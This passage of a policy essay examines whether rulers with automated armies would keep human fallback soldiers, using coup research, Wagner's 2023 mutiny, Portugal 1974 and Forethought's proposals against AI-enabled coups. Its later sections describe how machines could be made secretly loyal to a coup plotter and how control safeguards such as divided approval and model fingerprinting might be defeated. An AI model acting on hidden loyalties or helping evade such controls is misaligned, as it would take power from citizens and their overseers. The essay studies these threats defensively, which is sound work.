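A machine failure fits this description closely. The unit may be the strongest force in the capital on Monday and one of the weakest on Wednesday. In the example above, it could lock in 5x by seizing power. News that the repair is going well could then endanger the ruler if it arrives while the soldiers can still act. Fearon and Francois described something similar in new democracies, where clear signs that democracy is becoming secure can prompt the old elite to try to reverse it.

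A slow repair might make a bargain easier, because power would return to the ruler in small steps. The engineers could restart a tenth of the machines each time the ruler delivered a tenth of what he had promised, so neither side would have to trust the other with much at once. This would work for prisoners or gold, which the soldiers could keep after the last machine restarted, but not for a promise to govern differently, which the ruler could break as soon as the repair was complete. The crowd outside also might not wait for ten rounds of exchange.

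The ruler has the same reason to act early if he knows that a failure is coming, perhaps because he has scheduled a risky replacement of the machines' software or been warned of an attack on them. Since his power is about to fall, he could arrest the commander or move the unit out of the capital beforehand, much as rulers have timed purges for moments of strength. But he would be removing his protection just before he needed it. He could instead keep the unit and replace only its commander, but the soldiers might take that as the first step towards disbanding them.

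Powell also described a reason to fight that doesn't depend on a sudden shift. A side may lose more by deterring an enemy forever than by trying once to get rid of it. Suppose watching the unit uses up 1% of what each year in power is worth to the ruler. Doing this forever would be as bad for him as a 1% chance of losing power for good today. If he could disband the unit at a lower risk than that, he would gain by doing so, unless the protection he gave up was worth more than the gain.

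### Prigozhin's bargain

Russia had a short-lived, well-documented bargain of this kind in June 2023. The Wagner Group, a private military company under Yevgeny Prigozhin, had fought for Russia in Ukraine while Prigozhin publicly insulted the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. On 10 June the defence ministry ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin refused, and on the night of 23 June he began a mutiny.

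By the next morning Wagner had occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a southern city from which Russia was running much of the war. An armed column drove towards Moscow and shot down several military aircraft, killing crew members. President Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason and promised to punish it. That evening, when the column was about 200 kilometres from the capital, Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, announced a settlement. Prigozhin would send his men back and go to Belarus, and the state would drop the charges. When asked what guarantee Prigozhin had, the Kremlin's spokesman said it was Putin's word.

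Putin appeared at first to keep the deal that ended Wagner's mutiny in June 2023. The security service closed the criminal case on 27 June, and two days later Putin met Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin. On 12 July the defence ministry said that Wagner was handing over more than 2,000 pieces of equipment, including tanks, and some 2,500 tonnes of ammunition. On 23 August, two months after the mutiny began, a plane carrying Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, crashed north of Moscow, killing all ten people on board. American officials said early on that an explosion had probably brought it down. The Kremlin denied any involvement, and nobody has publicly proved who was responsible.

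If the Russian state did kill Prigozhin, events unfolded as the theory predicts. He acted when he was about to lose his power, won good terms while Moscow was vulnerable, gave up his heavy weapons and then died. Shoigu, whose removal he had demanded, stayed in the ministry until May 2024. But some of the settlement lasted. The state did not try Wagner's ordinary fighters for the mutiny, and many kept working for the state in Africa or under new contracts. Punishing them would have deprived Russia of soldiers when it was already short of them, and they posed little threat without their leader. A ruler with repaired machines might likewise spare useful soldiers and punish only their officers.

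Wagner's mutiny was very different from a machine failure because Putin's army and police were still working, though most of the army was far away in Ukraine and many commanders were slow to confront the column. Wagner had created the emergency, so Putin made concessions to stop its attack and owed it no gratitude. A unit that had saved its ruler might be treated better. Putin also needed two months to take Wagner apart, because he had to reassign people and collect tanks. An automated force could regain full strength in an afternoon, which would give the officers less time to hide, leave the country or bargain again.

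### Power that nobody uses

The soldiers may have more power while the machines are running than the argument so far suggests. If a ruler can't predict failures, mistreating the soldiers is always a risk, because he might need them tomorrow. He may therefore decide to treat them well all the time rather than only during failures, in which case they would influence him for decades without making any threats.

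Some more invented numbers suggest how much he would pay for this. Count a year in power as worth 1 to the ruler, let k be the yearly cost to him of treating the unit well, and let h be his yearly chance of losing power. With a discount factor of 0.95, his position is worth:

(1 − k)/[1 − 0.95(1 − h)]

In the earlier yearly example, grave failures come once in fifty years, and the ruler falls in 28% of them with the unit and 50% without it. If a well-treated unit behaves as in that example and a badly treated one stands aside, h is 0.56% with good treatment and 1% without it, and good treatment is worth its cost as long as k is below about 7%. For the ruler of a whole country, 7% of what power is worth would pay a few hundred soldiers extremely well.

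The soldiers couldn't push the ruler above that limit by threatening a coup during every failure, because he could disband them, if that was safe, and face the same 50% risk as with a unit that stood aside. Their power to deter him is therefore never greater than the value of keeping them plus whatever he would lose in the process of disbanding them.

The limit also depends on how far ahead the ruler looks. With a discount factor of 0.85, which might suit an elderly ruler or one with many other enemies, it drops from 7% to about 2.4%. If he thinks grave failures happen once in five hundred years, it is below 1% even for a patient ruler. Each year without a failure gives him some reason to lower his estimate of how often they happen. A failure would raise that estimate again, but the engineers would then fix the cause, and he might divide the machines between two separate systems so that they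 could not all fail together. Small outages several times a year would probably help the soldiers more than one disaster that everybody expects never to happen again.

The soldiers would also have to carry out their threat. A ruler who had neglected them for ten years could still offer them money during a failure, and they might well take it. Acemoglu and Robinson analyze a version of this problem in an appendix to their paper on the franchise. In their model, the elite can promise to keep paying the poor in quiet periods, and the poor can threaten to revolt later if the payments stop. But an elite that stops paying faces no revolt until the next crisis, when it can still save itself by granting the vote. The promise therefore holds only if crises are frequent enough, although they can be somewhat less frequent than they would need to be if the elite paid only during crises.

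Soldiers' unused power restrains a ruler only if he believes a grave failure is likely within the time he cares about and cannot predict when it will happen. The soldiers must know how he treats each of them and remember it as a group, which is difficult if he keeps replacing them. They must also be willing to refuse a last-minute bribe, and he must have no cheaper protection, such as a second human unit or a force of foreigners.

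Good treatment also must not make the soldiers much more dangerous to the ruler. Even a ruler who feared the next failure would therefore be more willing to give them higher pay and decent housing than ammunition, a permanent commander or a key to the machines.

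## Whom would the soldiers' power protect, and could law make it a check?

If the ruler fears a machine failure enough to want his human fallback unit on his side, the soldiers have leverage over him. They could use it to get better pay and safety for themselves, to replace him, or to make him stop jailing critics and torturing prisoners. Only the last use would protect the public from abuse, and the soldiers have the least reason to choose it.

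Officers tend to look after themselves first. General Salou Djibo, whose junta overthrew Niger's president in 2010, held elections, but he first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters (Goemans, 2014, *A coup for democracy*). Even an argument that coups can help democracy, quoted in *The good coup* (Keating, 2014), depends partly on self-interest, since a coup leader who allows elections may be able to "retire with his life and livelihood".

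### Whose relatives are in the crowd?

A ruler can easily exempt a small unit and the people close to it from his abuses. Suppose a ruler arrests one person in a thousand each year for political reasons in a country of 10 million. If each of 500 soldiers has 50 relatives and close friends, the soldiers care about 25,000 people, of whom the ruler would arrest about 25 a year. He could spare all 25,000, a quarter of one percent of the population, and hardly change his policy. With 100,000 conscripts, the same calculation gives up to 5 million people, half the country, and he couldn't spare that many without giving up many of the arrests.

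The methods a ruler uses to keep a unit loyal make this worse. Soldiers from a favoured ethnic group have few relatives among his victims, and foreign soldiers have none. Soldiers who live in a guarded compound with its own school and clinic may not know what life is like outside. Soldiers who have helped with the abuses also have reason to fear the ruler's opponents.

Conscripts drawn from the whole country would have more in common with the public. Tom Davidson of Forethought made a related point in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said that soldiers belong to the society they govern, and that a military government in Ghana gave up power after discontent had spread through much of the country.

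Conscripts leave after a year or two, so they can't build a shared memory of how the ruler has treated them. They have less training, and career officers usually decide what they are told. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters. China's leaders replaced him, and his army, which included many conscripts, moved against them anyway.

Professional soldiers sometimes hold back too. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Special forces, most of them career soldiers, broke into the building but did not drag the lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after he declared it, and he gave way before dawn. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that commanders who refused orders that night probably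 prevented something much worse. The soldiers served in a democracy where parliament could still vote and courts were likely to punish them for obeying, which may have mattered more than how the army recruited them.

### What usually follows a coup

The public might benefit if the soldiers replaced the ruler, even if that was not why they did it. Political scientists have argued for years about how often the public does benefit.

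Marinov and Goemans (2013), in *Coups and Democracy*, found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, but that competitive elections followed most later ones. *Electoral Reversals*, an earlier draft of their work, put the share after 1990 at 74% within five years, using data that ended in 2001. They argue that after the Soviet Union collapsed, coup leaders in poor countries had few sources of aid besides Western donors, who withheld it from those who did not hold elections. The countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold elections. A country rich enough to automate its army probably doesn't need Western aid, so this pressure might have little effect there.

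Elections are also a weak test. A critique that Oxford University Press (2016) published pointed out that rulers can use them to entrench themselves.

Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy*, used a stricter test. They studied authoritarian countries from 1950 to 2008 and asked whether a coup attempt made a country more likely to become a democracy. According to Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015), they looked for attempts in the previous two years and counted a country as democratising if it rose from below 6 to 6 or more on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They found that coups promoted democracy, especially in countries that were otherwise unlikely to get it. They argued that a successful plotter needs legitimacy and economic growth, and that a ruler who survives an attempt has learned that he must reform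 to stay in power.

The same blog post reports that two years after 227 successful coups, 41% of the countries were in the same broad category of regime as before, 40% were less democratic and only 18% were more democratic. Both findings can be true, because if a country's chance of democracy was tiny, a coup could double it and still usually bring no improvement.

In *Are coups good for democracy*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues disputed the more hopeful result. They left out coups against democracies because those countries often return to democracy quickly, which makes coups look better than they are. Between 1950 and 1989, 14% of successful coups against dictatorships were followed by democracy within two years. Between 1990 and 2015, 40% were. New dictatorships were still more common, at 56% in the earlier period and 50% in the later one. They also compared government killings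 of civilians in the year before and the year after 49 coup attempts. Deaths fell after only one attempt, though in most cases the number did not change.

The dispute is partly about what to compare. Derpanopoulos and colleagues compared years with and without coups under the same regime, and found no significant link between coups and democracy. The political scientist Michael Miller compared years within the same country, across all its regimes, and found that coups helped democracy. Comparing within regimes removes a source of confusion, because military regimes have many coups and also tend to democratise for other reasons. But it leaves less variation to learn from, since many regimes never have a coup and each can democratise only once.

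In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) offered a way to reconcile some of these results. They suspected that what follows a coup depends on whether the public has mobilised. Using data on all countries from 1950 to 2019, they looked for nonviolent campaigns of more than 1,000 people demanding a change of regime. They used exact dates so that a campaign that began after a reform did not count as its cause. They also assumed that the effect of each coup or campaign halved every two years.

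Coups made both kinds of change more likely. A country's Polity score changed in 25% of years during or soon after a coup attempt, and in only 6% of other years. Among countries that weren't democracies, a successful coup without a campaign lowered the score by about one point in its first year, and a campaign without a coup raised it by about 1.1. Adding up the estimates gives a rise of about 1.7 for a campaign with a successful coup, and about 2.3 for a campaign with a failed coup.

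The result for successful coups is less secure than it looks. When the two researchers included democracies, their estimates for a successful coup with a campaign add up to a rise of only about 0.1. Like Miller, they compared years within countries, so their work doesn't settle the argument about comparisons. The gains also may not last. The researchers cite Miller's finding that half of all democratic transitions after coups fail within ten years.

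On this evidence, the public would have more reason for hope if the machines failed during an uprising than if a bad software update stopped them when there was no unrest. But Dahl and Gleditsch's explanation depends on the new ruler being weak. He makes concessions because rivals threaten him and soldiers might change sides if ordered to shoot. A coup leader who took over an automated force and had it repaired would have much less to fear from rivals or disloyal soldiers.

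### Portugal in 1974

Portugal is the standard example of a coup that led to democracy. On 25 April 1974 the Armed Forces Movement, made up mostly of captains and majors, overthrew a 48-year-old dictatorship. The movement had begun the year before as a complaint that the government had made it easier for conscript officers to be promoted ahead of career officers. By the time of the coup it wanted to end Portugal's wars in its African colonies and change how the government treated the military. Dahl and Gleditsch note that democracy was not a goal at the outset.

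During the coup, a brigadier loyal to the government ordered a tank crew to fire on the rebels in central Lisbon. The gunner, a corporal, refused, whereas an obedient machine would have fired.

Crowds ignored appeals to stay at home and joined the soldiers in the streets. Some of the officers were close to the Communist Party, and many people feared a Marxist dictatorship. A year after the coup, the country elected an assembly to write a constitution. Anti-communist rallies that year strengthened the moderate officers, who put down a revolt by far-left soldiers in November. A council of officers kept the power to strike down laws until 1982.

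So the officers began with their own grievances, and the public pushed the result towards democracy. That gives some hope that a self-interested unit could do some good. But Portugal had a large conscript army, worn out by thirteen years of war, and the plotters were junior officers with little stake in the regime. Albrecht and colleagues found that successful coups from the lower and middle ranks can open the way to democracy, while those from the top usually preserve autocracy under new leaders. A well-paid palace unit would be more like the senior officers.

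The order of events was unusual too. In most of Dahl and Gleditsch's cases where a coup and a campaign fell in the same year, the campaign came first. They found only three in which the campaign emerged after the coup with no earlier mobilisation. Soldiers who seize power when no campaign is under way therefore can't count on one forming later and changing their motives for the better.

### Keeping soldiers by law

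So far we have assumed that one ruler decides what happens to the unit. In a state with a working legislature and courts, other people could decide. They might want to keep human soldiers because the head of government can't fully control them, which is the same reason a dictator would want to disband them.

The head of government could not then be the only person who appoints, commands and dismisses the unit's leaders. The United States has a similar arrangement, in which each state's National Guard is under its governor, but federal law lets the president take command in some circumstances, as Donald Trump did in California in June 2025 over the governor's objections. An exception for emergencies would be a particular problem for a fallback unit, because the machine failure it is kept for would be an emergency.

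A unit meant to resist the executive needs money that the executive can't withhold, perhaps a budget fixed for ten years. But legislatures have traditionally controlled armies by threatening to stop paying them, and the US Constitution forbids funding the army for more than two years at a time. A ten-year budget might therefore be unconstitutional if the unit counted as part of the army.

The unit would also need its own ammunition, vehicles and radios that didn't depend on the automated force's network. Even then, a few thousand people with rifles couldn't defeat working machines. If they refused an order, the president could send the machines instead, much as China's leaders found another general in 1989. For refusal to matter, the law would have to make the machines depend on the soldiers. A statute could forbid machines to enter parliament or use force against a crowd without the unit's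 consent, and engineers could enforce this by giving the unit a cryptographic key like the one described earlier. The soldiers would then have a role every day, not just when the machines failed.

A duty to refuse illegal orders is the easiest part to write into law. German law already forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. But soldiers often can't tell whether an order is illegal. Clearing a square could be ordinary policing or the start of a coup. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law, and its Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had broken the rules for doing so. The soldiers at parliament had to decide that night. A statute could help by naming someone, such as a judge on duty, who must quickly say whether an order is legal, and by giving the unit a way to reach that person when the networks are down.

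Protection from disbandment may be the weakest part of such a law. President Aristide disbanded Haiti's army in 1995 even though the constitution still provided for one. A subtler president could keep the unit but stop filling its vacancies. Courts could order him to recruit, but he could appeal for years while the soldiers retired.

If the protections worked, the country would have an armed body that its elected leaders couldn't defund, command or abolish. Chile shows what can go wrong. Under the constitution left by General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, elected presidents could not freely dismiss the heads of the armed forces, and a separate law gave the forces a tenth of the state copper company's export sales. Pinochet remained army commander until 1998, and the army used its protected position to shield his family. In May 1993, while officials were looking into payments the army had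 made to his son, soldiers in combat gear gathered at army headquarters opposite the presidential palace.

Some statistical evidence supports this worry. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports a student project covering 150 countries over four decades, in which military influence in government was by far the strongest predictor of coup risk. This doesn't prove that influence causes coups, since armies that are already dangerous tend to gain influence, but it is a reason to be wary of giving soldiers a permanent place in the constitution.

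A legislature could reduce the danger by letting the unit block certain uses of the machines but never command them. It could also recruit the soldiers by lottery, keep them in several cities under different commanders, and allow two-thirds of lawmakers to dismiss any commander. These rules would work best while the automated force could enforce them. If that force failed, the country would have to rely on the soldiers' respect for the law, which would be risky in a country with a recent coup but may be reasonable in an old democracy. Davidson, in the AXRP interview, described American soldiers as strongly opposed to breaking the law and confident that their colleagues felt the same.

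### Putting the check in the machines

Designers could instead try to make the machines refuse. In 2025, Forethought recommended training AI systems to follow the law and take no part in coups. A machine trained this way might refuse as the Lisbon gunner did. It would not need courage and could not be bribed, and every other machine with the same software would refuse too.

Forethought's researchers said they did not know how such a system should handle an ambiguous law when each side claims to be obeying it. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal, so the rules would have to forbid them separately. Davidson suggested that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. That might work for Yoon's martial law, but it would help little in a country where judges had never been free to act in good faith. If a dictator writes the laws, an AI that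 follows them would be obeying him.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised the opposite worry, that machines could enforce the law too well. His example was the United States, which exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson agreed this was a real problem and said there is no neutral setting. Once a government has automated its army, it has decided, perhaps without noticing, which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis.

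Forces that refuse to join a coup may also not stop it. Davidson argued that a plotter might need only 10% of the machines to be secretly loyal to him if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a chaotic crisis. Designers could program the 90% to fight back, but then a false alarm, or a skilful lie about who was staging the coup, could start a battle in the capital. Human soldiers make the same mistakes, but they rarely all make them at the same time.

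Forethought's other main proposal was to divide control so that no single person commands enough machines to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, or would need approval from several, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Requiring more approvals can also block legitimate orders, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of winning over any one official, and each official has a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency. If all three officials must approve an order, the plotter has only a 0.1% chance of success, but a legitimate order has only a 73% chance of going through. If any two are enough, those figures become 2.8% and 97%, which seems much better overall. But this works only if the officials are independent of one another. If the president appoints all three, winning over one may mean winning over all of them.

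Forethought also wanted armies to buy from several AI developers, so that one developer's secret loyalty could not spread through the whole force. Davidson went further, suggesting that one company's system could drive each robot while another's could shut it down. This should make capture harder, but it would probably make outages more common. If each system has a 2% yearly chance of a grave failure and the robots need both, the chance that they stop in a given year is almost 4%. A country that adopted this safeguard would therefore need human soldiers more.

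Very little of this is law. In the United States, the main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive that officials could rescind at any time, as Forethought pointed out in its later proposals. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The update might stop a rogue general, but it would not protect against a president, who is at the top of the chain.

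Companies have tried to set their own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the Department of War (the Pentagon) over how the military could use its AI. Max Tegmark praised the refusal in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), but said basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy and asked lawmakers to act. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, has drafted legislation on military AI. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation supports it and wants Congress to require at least five safeguards, including a human in the loop.

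Forethought's later proposals are more specific about domestic force. They would cap how much autonomous force one person can command, require approval by several people, and use software to keep weapons out of certain places. The government would have to log its use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, and suspicious behaviour would automatically trigger a report to a court or a congressional committee. Forethought identifies the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, as a realistic way to enact such rules. It also concedes that some rules could slow the army's adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy is no use if the country loses to a foreign enemy.

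A president who controlled the software could remove a rule from the machines with one update, and it might take an expert with full access to notice. Forethought proposes recording a digital fingerprint of each AI model after training, storing it in several places and checking continually that nothing has changed. That would help as long as the president couldn't dismiss the people doing the checking. Disbanding several thousand soldiers is slower and much harder to hide than updating software, and the soldiers could complain to the courts and the press before it was finished. This gives a democracy a good reason to keep some human soldiers even if its machines already refuse illegal orders.
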